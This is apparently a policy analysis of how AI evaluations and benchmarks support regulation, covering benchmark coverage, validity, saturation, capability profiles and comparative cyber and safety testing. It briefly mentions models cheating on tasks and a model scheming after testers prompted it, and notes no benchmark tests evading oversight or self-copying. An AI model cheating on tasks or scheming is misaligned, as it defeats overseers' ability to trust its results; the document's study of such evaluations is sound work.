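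On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. (One question could count towards both.) No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the code's four main risks. The last column below counts only questions about the capabilities most central to each risk:

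| Risk | Labels counted | As a share of all questions | Labels for the central capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

Even these totals overstate coverage. The figure for manipulation comes mostly from questions about hallucination and social bias. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, which the study counted because a wrong answer could be a hallucination. Of the 844 labels for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment with human values, and most of those questions are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

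The small counts are less certain than they look, because the experts' sample probably couldn't show how well Gemini recognised the rarest categories. If 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average. The broad finding is still believable, because general-knowledge exams and tests of social bias aren't designed to show whether a model can copy itself.

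The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and a SecureBio test that OpenAI and Anthropic both report using. They acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but say these are not part of a standard system of public accountability.

*Bench-2-CoP* is therefore strong evidence against accepting scores on popular general benchmarks as proof of compliance. It is much weaker evidence against evaluations designed for a particular danger, which the EU code already expects from makers of the riskiest models. Gaps in benchmark coverage are also no reason to doubt a positive result from a test that does address the danger. Prandi and colleagues want regulators to combine benchmarks with red-teaming and monitoring of models in use, and researchers to build tests for the neglected risks.

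Officials can catch some mismatches between claims and tests by asking the three questions in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? The brief's example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Safety claims raise the same issue. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

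### From the test to the world

Even a relevant test is run in a particular setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in September 2026 that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much about settings the testers didn't try. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several systems working together.

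Mallen and others nonetheless defended the value of the results. Mallen said there was now fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on a task don't do so to serve a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, said that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety, though it is hard to say whether they are sufficient. Manheim similarly argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that the common alternative to imperfect evaluations in government is policy without evidence. These are good reasons to test models and use the results, but even the best available evidence can be too weak to justify approving a dangerous product.

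Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are especially hard to test. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes three places where a test can go wrong. The tasks may not represent the intended ability, simulated users may not behave like real people, and the grader may make mistakes. Caban suggests multiplying the share of valid information that survives each stage:

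overall validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × grading validity

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this formula as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that errors at different stages are independent. Nobody has measured the grading term for the benchmarks Caban examined, so the formula is more useful for finding weak points than for correcting a score.

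Some of these errors make positive results unreliable too. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one airline-booking test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that success proves ability therefore holds only if the task requires the ability. A regulator could easily check this by running a do-nothing agent through the test before using a score to impose a duty.

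Caban also recommends stricter checks on graders when more depends on the result. Before a score is used to decide deployment or compliance, Caban says the graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Of the 55 papers on testing agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic of this kind.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark that works well today may be much less informative in a year. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

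score = quality + bias + noise / validity

Quality is whatever the benchmark is supposed to measure. Bias is any systematic gap between the score and that quality, such as one caused by questions leaking into the training data. Noise is random error, and validity is how well the questions separate leading models. Halving validity doubles the typical random error in a score.

For example, suppose one model is truly 5 points better than another, bias affects both equally, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If validity starts at 1, the better model gets the higher score about 96% of the time. If validity then halves every year while both models stay the same, this falls to 81% after one year and 67% after two.

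An evaluation becomes less valid as models improve because a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. In the item response theory formula introduced earlier, a question provides p × (1 − p) information, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, but only 0.045 when the model is three units above it and p is about 0.95. Validity falls faster when questions leak or when developers tune models to the test, which they also do to climb leaderboards.

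Models can match or approach human scores soon after a benchmark is released. Models beat the human score on the language benchmark SuperGLUE in about 18 months, according to Esposito and Zhang. Transformer reports a biology example from LAB-Bench, which was released in July 2024. Two months later, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% for human experts with internet access.

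New questions can restore validity, but Esposito and Zhang expect them to become increasingly expensive, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard for the best models. They also expect companies to spend too little on new questions, since a good benchmark benefits many people who don't pay for it.

Their evidence about cost comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, the work paid 15–25% more per hour than their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This fits the idea that the expertise needed is scarce. But the data come from one platform and cover AI training work as well as evaluation, so they don't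 show how fast the cost of writing benchmark questions rises. That cost may rise more slowly in fields such as cybersecurity, where testers can take hard problems from real software and a program can check the answers.

The decline also matters less for some uses than for others. Esposito and Zhang define validity by how well a benchmark separates the leading models, which is what someone ranking them needs. A regulator with a fixed threshold needs questions near that threshold, which doesn't move as the leading models improve. If the threshold is a novice's skill at planning an attack, the regulator can still use the same questions to find which small, cheap models have reached it, as long as the questions haven't leaked.

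Leaked questions can inflate scores, and the effect depends on what the test is for. Inflated scores on a test for dangerous abilities cause false alarms and further testing, but on a test of medical competence they could lead a hospital to trust a weak model. Leaks are therefore a bigger problem for approvals based on competence than for restrictions based on danger. Esposito and Zhang would protect the live questions, replace them regularly and publish the procedures behind them.

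### Who has to prove what

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, objects to where evaluations place the burden of proof, a problem that better tests would not solve. It argues that companies should have to show that their research is safe before continuing, because most leading experts accept that AI could cause human extinction but disagree widely about how likely this is and how to make advanced systems safe. Evaluators, it says, instead assume that companies may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay calls this "a complete reversal of the burden of proof".

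The essay also argues that evaluators are too dependent on the companies for approval to rest on their evaluations, because companies decide who gets access and on what terms. Evaluators' own disclosures lend this some support. According to NPR, for example, METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

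One reader replied beneath the essay that where no law restricts AI, people who want one already have to make the case for it, and evaluations can help them do so. The same reader compared AI with medicines. A 1962 US law made drug companies prove their products were safe and effective before selling them, but it followed a public scandal and built on decades of weaker regulation. Another reader argued that it is hard for lawmakers to require tests that nobody has developed yet.

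The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, has since called for companies to carry more of the burden. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposes that independent testers examine models above a compute threshold and that the authorities block or reverse a release if a model falls short of high safety standards. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the essay.

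A rule like this would make clean results more important, so the lower-bound problem would matter more. Much would depend on who had the burden of proof when the evidence was inconclusive. Suppose outside testers have four days with a model and find nothing. Such a short test helps the company if it may release the model unless someone proves danger, but counts against the company if it must first justify the assumptions behind the result, as in *Declare and Justify*.

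People may still read a clean result as official clearance. The UK institute declines to call any system safe, and California's lawmakers tried to prevent a similar misunderstanding. Their bill to create a commission that would write standards for AI auditors required the commission to state that publishing a standard does not endorse any system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. A company whose model meets a state standard will probably advertise that anyway, and customers may not read the disclaimer.

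Worrying results can also lose their force if nobody acts on them. When Leicht wrote *The AI Eval Political Economy*, OpenAI's o1 model was new and no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release. Developers were publishing worrying findings and releasing the models anyway, and Leicht feared that this would teach everyone to ignore such findings. If o1 caused no serious harm, opponents of regulation could later point out that evaluators had worried about it too.

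Readers also disagreed about whether a model that schemed after testers had prompted it to was showing a dangerous ability or merely following instructions. People who disagree about this would struggle to agree on where to set a threshold, for triggers as well as approvals. Fixing thresholds in advance would help only if people could agree on what the test showed.

Leicht suggests that each set of results come with a recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. It should also be clear whether a finding concerns the model itself or the direction the technology is heading. Evaluators may be reluctant to make recommendations, since these involve judgments about acceptable risk as well as measurements. Leicht accepts that someone else could combine the results and then make the recommendations.

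## The case for diagnostic use

To recommend releasing a model with limits, one of the options Leicht has in mind, officials have to specify the limits. They can do this only if they know what the model does well, what it does badly and which of its abilities are dangerous. In the earlier example, model A's weak medical score and strong cyber score were both reasons to restrict it, and they would still be reasons if A ranked two places lower.

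Supporters of diagnostic use also argue that being able to predict a system's failures matters more than its average score. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at one metre and at three. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts doesn't help unless the coach also knows how high the bars were. Prunty and colleagues think a weaker system that fails predictably can be much easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because its owner can keep it away from the tasks it fails instead of having people check everything it does. This only helps if the weaker system is good enough at the remaining tasks.

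### How ADeLe builds a profile

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method for making such predictions, described by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It starts by scoring tasks on 18 rubrics, each of which measures how much of one thing a task demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. For example, in one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

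GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also scored, its scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels the five agreed on.

The researchers then run a model on these questions and, for each ability, plot its success rate against the level of demand. At each level, they keep only questions that demand no more of any other ability, so that a failure probably reflects the ability they are measuring. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and the model's score for that ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The 18 scores form the model's profile.

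For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions selected for knowledge of natural science, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. The effect of question difficulty on average scores helps explain why people disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

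Finally, the researchers compare the profile with the demands of a new task. In their example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. An official who knows this can restrict tasks that rely heavily on that ability and still permit others.

### How well the predictions work

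The best predictions come from a separate classifier for each of the 15 models tested, rather than from the profile alone. Each classifier learns which questions its model tends to get right, using the demand scores and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared these classifiers with two alternatives. One used word embeddings, which represent the words of a question as numbers, and the other was a small language model trained to predict success from the question's text.

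The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Using the model's average score as the prediction also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

| Source of the questions | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
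|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the classifier has seen | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

These are averages across the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but this figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right.

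The last row matters most to a regulator, because people will use a model for tasks that no benchmark covered. Demand scores did best there on average, but their advantage varied by model. For GPT-4o, they had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.74 for the trained language model. For OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall score in the study, the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results for such models to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5.

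Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the same questions would probably reveal less about them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, and the ADeLe Team has since acknowledged that AI has advanced quickly and asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

The rubrics can also show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team examined 14 benchmarks and found that nine, including a test of medical calculations, did not properly measure any of the abilities their designers said they measured. One common problem was a narrow range of difficulty.

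### What "capability" means

Even a plain average assumes something about what a capability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state this assumption, because common ways of analysing the same answers measure different things:

- **Average scores** treat capability as typical performance on a particular mix of questions. Every question counts equally, and any remaining error is random.
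- **Item response theory** treats capability as a position on a scale, which the analyst infers from successes and failures on questions of known difficulty.
- **Skill-mastery models**, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models, treat capability as a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks.

Suppose a test for a pharmacy assistant has ten questions. Four require knowledge of drugs, four require arithmetic and two require both. One AI model knows the drugs but can't do the arithmetic, and another can do the arithmetic but doesn't know the drugs. Leaving aside slips and lucky guesses, each gets four questions right, a score of 40%. The simple item response formula also gives them the same ability, because on a fixed set of questions its estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. A skill-mastery model would show that the first needs a calculator and the second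 needs a drug reference.

Skill-mastery models account for luck with two probabilities per question. The "slip" is the chance that a test-taker with all the required skills answers wrongly, and the "guess" is the chance that one without them answers correctly. If a question on a single skill has a slip of 10% and a guess of 25%, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skill by 0.90 / 0.25, or 3.6. A wrong answer divides them by 0.75 / 0.10, or 7.5. Starting from even odds, three correct answers raise the probability of mastery to about 98%, if luck on one question is independent of luck on the others.

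Independence is a strong assumption for AI. Jo and Wilson point out that language models fail systematically when a question's wording or format changes, whereas these theories treat such errors as random noise. Jo and Wilson therefore used several phrasings of each question when they tested seven open models on eight tasks.

Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model had the same average on two tasks and a lower ability score on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Two skill-based analyses also produced different results for social reasoning. In the first, poor social reasoning was the only possible explanation for failures at recommending films. The second included world knowledge as a separate skill, attributed some of the failures to it, and gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning.

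A diagnosis can depend on the analyst's list of skills even when nobody disputes the answers. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which conditions the testers held fixed. They also recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories. Before imposing a limit on a model, an official would want to know if the limit was needed under one theory but not under another.

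### The OECD's nine indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built a profile of AI's abilities for officials who can't interpret benchmark results themselves. Its nine AI Capability Indicators cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; learning and memory; judging information and one's own thinking; vision; handling objects; and robotics. Each indicator has five levels, from problems AI has already solved (level 1) to matching every aspect of the human ability (level 5).

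According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a rating shows the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Experts use test results where they can and their own judgement where good tests don't exist, as with creativity and social interaction. The ADeLe Team prefers profiles based on experimental results but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and may be useful to policymakers.

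The OECD placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. It finalised these ratings in November 2024 and left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for the next edition. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to AI in December 2026. The scales may stay useful for longer because they describe human abilities, which change slowly.

The indicators also describe the state of the art across the field. A particular system may lack some of the abilities described at a level, so an official can't use the published ratings to decide whether a product is fit for a job. The ratings are better suited to questions about schools and employment. OECD (2026) maps the indicators to occupations and finds that language and reasoning systems affect some occupations most, while others are more exposed to robotics and machine vision. A single score for AI progress would hide that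 difference.

### Threshold tests and ranking tests need different tasks

Evaluators need different tasks to check whether a model has reached a fixed level than to find the best model, because a task gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

The earlier measure of this information, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, follows from the success curve in the item response formula. The curve's slope is p × (1 − p), and the steeper it is, the more a small difference in ability changes the chance of success. The variance of a single answer, which measures its random variation, is also p × (1 − p). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance, which equals p × (1 − p).

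The typical error in an estimate of ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the tasks. With 100 well-matched tasks, each providing 0.25 of information, the error is 0.2 units. If the tasks are three units too easy or too hard, each provides about 0.045, and the error rises to 0.47. Testers would need about 550 of these poorly matched tasks to reduce the error to 0.2.

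Suppose a regulator sets a minimum ability of 0, and the two leading models have abilities of 3 and 3.5. The table shows the scores the item response formula predicts for these two models and two others near the minimum.

| Model's ability | Score on 100 tasks of difficulty 0 | Score on 100 tasks of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (just below the minimum) | 38% | 3% |
| 0.5 (just above the minimum) | 62% | 8% |
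| 3 (second best) | 95% | 50% |
| 3.5 (best) | 97% | 62% |

On the easier test, the two models near the minimum are about 24 points apart, and the typical random error in that gap is about 7 points. The leaders are only 2 points apart, with an error of nearly 3, so the test can't reliably rank them. Both clearly meet the minimum, because a model below it would have almost no chance of scoring 95%. On the harder test, the leaders are 12 points apart, with an error of 7, but the models near the minimum are only 5 points apart, with an error of 3.

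A benchmark that has become too easy to distinguish the leading models can still check whether a model meets a fixed minimum. Tests of function calling, in which a model issues correctly formed commands to other software, may soon become this easy. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, reports a frontier score of 0.97 for them. This score combines the best result by any model on each task, so few tasks remain that no model can do, but individual models may still differ noticeably.

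A minimum can also be high. A hospital might want a model to succeed on 95% of routine cases, which under the formula requires an ability about three units above the difficulty of those cases. The most informative tasks for checking that minimum would then be much harder than the routine work. Testers could avoid relying on the formula by using routine cases, but they would need more cases. Ranking and threshold tests can also share tasks when the threshold is close to the ability of the leading models, as it may be for the most serious cyber dangers.

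### Who chooses the dimensions

Critics can object that a profile covers only the strengths and weaknesses its designers thought to include. ADeLe has 18 scales and the OECD has nine. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities, some of them different from ADeLe's, and ended with eight. They dropped two because the language models scoring the questions gave conflicting ratings of how much each question required them. One of these was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, so an employer whose staff must remember to give a second dose at noon would find nothing about that ability in the final profile. They then merged many of the other capabilities because questions that required one tended to require another.

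ADeLe's general scales also don't directly measure dangerous skills such as hacking, or what a model is inclined to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that researchers should measure these propensities too.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of dimensions matters little if researchers then test how well the dimensions predict performance and keep the useful ones. The evidence supports this for prediction, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set. But if different sets of dimensions predict equally well, good predictions don't show that a profile has identified the real cause of a failure. Officials therefore have better grounds for using the profile to forecast performance than to explain it. Even the forecasts may fail on kinds of task not included in the test.

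### Adding up a profile

Anyone who has the ability profiles of several systems can rank them, but the order can depend on how the levels are averaged. Suppose one system has two abilities at levels 9 and 1, and another has both at level 4. The first system leads 5 to 4 on the ordinary average but trails 3 to 4 on the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two levels, which penalises a serious weakness more heavily.

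Prunty and colleagues use a geometric mean to combine their profiles. They asked 410 employees in six areas of work to choose their most important activities, pick the five capabilities each activity needed most and divide 100 points among them. These points became the weights in a suitability score for each of six AI systems. The score shows which systems fit an activity better than others, but not whether any of them is good enough to do it.

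The weights in job-specific rankings at least come from a stated job, so a system could rank first for warehouse work and third for programming. In practice, the rankings may often be similar, because employees in different fields tended to value the same core capabilities.

Level 4 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge may also differ in difficulty. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to fix this by tying ADeLe's levels to the share of the world's population that could succeed at each one. This would make thresholds easier to explain to the public, but it would also make an overall average seem more justified.

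The defence of profiles is that people who add up the scores still have the separate ones. A hospital can ignore the total and check the score for the ability it needs, which it can't do if the evaluator publishes only the total.

### From the model to the application

A profile usually describes a model answering questions, but people use products that combine a model with instructions, data and other software. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at EPAM, a software consultancy, tested models inside small but complete applications and found that this difference matters. In one experiment, the same configuration change raised accuracy at recognising what users wanted by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third.

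Another of their applications converts databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, an open-source alternative. When they checked 216 converted pieces against a real Oracle database, they could show that only 108 were correct. They warn that a converted piece can install without errors and still behave differently from the original. A profile of the model's coding ability would not show how many of these conversions worked.

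One reply is that a model's general abilities largely carry over from one test to another. *PACE* (2026) argues that fixing real software requires planning, writing code and checking it. Cheaper tests measure all of these skills, so they should in principle predict how well an agent performs. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence. It tested six open-weight models on several agent benchmarks with different supporting software, and strong models tended to do well throughout, although their exact order changed. These changes in order matter more to someone ranking similar models than to an official who wants to know roughly what one model can do.

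Prunty and colleagues accept that a profile can't replace a trial. They compare the profile to an aptitude test, which helps an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period. A regulator could likewise use a general profile to decide which uses deserve a trial, and then test the finished application.

The second stage is expensive because each application needs its own data and its own way of checking the results. Grynets and colleagues refuse to compare numbers from different contexts or publish a universal ranking, and some of their comparisons rest on small samples or single runs. Their three deployments responded differently to the same configuration change, so a regulator would probably have to repeat the test whenever a company significantly changed the application, even if the model stayed the same.

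## The case for comparative use

Testing a finished application against a fixed minimum works only if someone has set the minimum, and often nobody has. A public agency may want a chatbot in a language that has no safety benchmark, and officials who worry about cyber-attacks may not be able to state how much hacking skill is too much. Both can still find out whether one model is safer or more dangerous than another. Supporters of comparison argue that relative results can be sound even when absolute ones are not. Some decisions also require comparison. A buyer has to pick one product, the danger of a new model depends on what is already available, and governments want to know which country is ahead.

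### Comparing without a standard

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a Norwegian agency choosing a model to give guidance on public services. The main collection of benchmarks of Norwegian language skills has no safety tests, and multilingual safety benchmarks leave out Norwegian.

SimpleAudit uses two other models to test each candidate model. An "auditor" plays the user and probes the candidate over several turns. A "judge" then rates the conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The candidate's score is its average rating, rescaled to 0–100.

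Nobody has a set of correct ratings to compare with the judge's, so the researchers checked whether the scores behave as a measurement should. They compared ordinary models with copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests. With reliable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time. The model being tested also affected scores more than the auditor or the judge did. Averaging repeated runs made the scores stable. For ordinary models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

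The auditor and the judge still had large effects, so an absolute score means little here. If a lenient judge gives two models 60 and 50, and a harsh judge gives them 45 and 35, these scores don't show whether either model is safe, but both judges put the first model 10 points ahead. Gautam and colleagues found that reliable judges mostly disagreed about the level of the scores, not the order of the models. Changing the auditor is more of a problem, because a very strong auditor makes every model fail and the differences between them disappear.

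The researchers then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four sizes, although its lead at the smallest was within random error. At the largest size it led by 6 points and failed critically in 15.3% of scenarios, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma in scenarios about language at three of the four sizes. Its largest version also averaged only 43.7 out of 100, so an agency could reasonably conclude that Borealis was the safer of the two and still decide against using either.

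### What a new model adds

If anyone can already download a model that is good at planning cyber-attacks, releasing a similar one adds little danger. The EU's use of reference models relies on this reasoning, as do rules that approve a medical device because it is equivalent to one already approved.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a few days before the company planned to publish its weights for anyone to download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench,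 which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

For misuse, the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more than the comparison with the US leaders, because the developers of closed models can monitor and ban users, whereas nobody can recall published weights. K3 looks weak beside the US leaders, which gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, while K3 never did. But the comparison with GLM-5.2 shows that K3 would give attackers new capabilities. K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

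Judging each model against the last one has a weakness, because small increases in risk add up. If each new model is allowed to raise an attacker's odds of success by a quarter, ten releases could raise them about ninefold. A regulator who relies on this comparison therefore also needs a fixed limit.

### Grades that move with the field

AILuminate, the safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, builds a comparison into its grades. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, sends a chatbot prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and measures the share of responses that are unsafe. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how most grades depend on a ratio:

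ratio = system's share of unsafe responses / reference system's share

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses unsafe |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by finding the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the worse of their scores. At least two widely available systems therefore earn "Good" or better, so a company can't easily complain that the standard is impossible to meet. The standard rises as small open models become safer.

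Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and a company's chatbot does so 1.8% of the time. The ratio is 0.9, and the chatbot is "Good". If the reference later improves to 1%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 1.8 and becomes "Fair". If the reference improves to 0.6%, the chatbot becomes "Poor", although it is no more dangerous. A buyer would want to know that safer products had appeared. The grade would be less useful to a regulator setting a minimum, because the best two small open models would still be "Good" even if every such model were unsafe. Only "Excellent" has a fixed requirement, and no system met it when MLCommons published the first version of the benchmark.

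The ratio also helps with errors in grading. MLCommons uses a set of AI models to decide which answers are unsafe, and these models often flag harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues note that the same bias affects the reference system's results, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. The remaining effect can still change a grade. If a chatbot's true rate is 2% and the reference's is 1%, the ratio is 2 and the grade is "Fair". If the graders also flag 2% of harmless answers, the measured rates are about 4% and 3%, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the grade rises to "Good". The difference between the two rates would be about 1 percentage point with or without these errors.

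### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has used comparison to measure the gap in AI capability between countries. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and was about eight months behind the US frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests, whose tasks developers should not have seen. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was a set of non-public abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside parties may have seen these puzzles.

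| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
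| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **749** |

V4's cyber score is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

The overall scores come from the simple, one-parameter version of item response theory. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. According to CAISI, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so

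odds ratio = 3^(difference in points / 200)

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which gives it 3^2.3, or about 12.5 times the odds. Opus 4.6 leads by 199 points and has about three times the odds. Each score has a margin of error of just under 30 points. If the errors are independent, the first ratio is probably between 10 and 16 and the second between 2.4 and 3.7. (CAISI later described its scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the first ratio about 14. The May figure was probably rounded.)

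Odds of 12.5 to 1 imply different gaps in success rate on easy and hard tasks. If V4 has a 90% chance of success on a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 99%. If V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 93%, and if V4 has 10%, 58%.

The percentages in the table seem to show smaller gaps than this. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5's 79% and V4's 46% imply an odds ratio of only 4.4. Averaging over tasks can explain much of the difference. If V4 had a 90% chance on half the tasks in a test and a 10% chance on the other half, it would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 79%. The odds ratio between those scores is 3.7, even though it is 12.5 on every task. Averaging is a less convincing explanation for FrontierScience, where the two models scored 79% and 74%. A single scale of ability probably fits that benchmark poorly.

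### Testing the ranking

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, yet its overall score is 199 points lower. If one ability determined every result, V4 could have won those four only by luck. Luck may explain some of the wins, since V4's leads were between 1 and 5 points and the OTIS test has only 30 problems. But V4 may also be slightly better at competition mathematics and much worse at other things, which a single score can't show.

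The order is still hard to change by adjusting the weights. GPT-5.5 equalled or beat V4 on every benchmark, so no set of weights could put V4 ahead. V4 equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks that both completed. Only the order of Opus and V4 depends on the weights. Averaging the percentages with equal weight for each domain gives Opus 70.7 and V4 63.1. With the other four domains weighted equally, mathematics would need about 79% of the total weight for V4 to match Opus.

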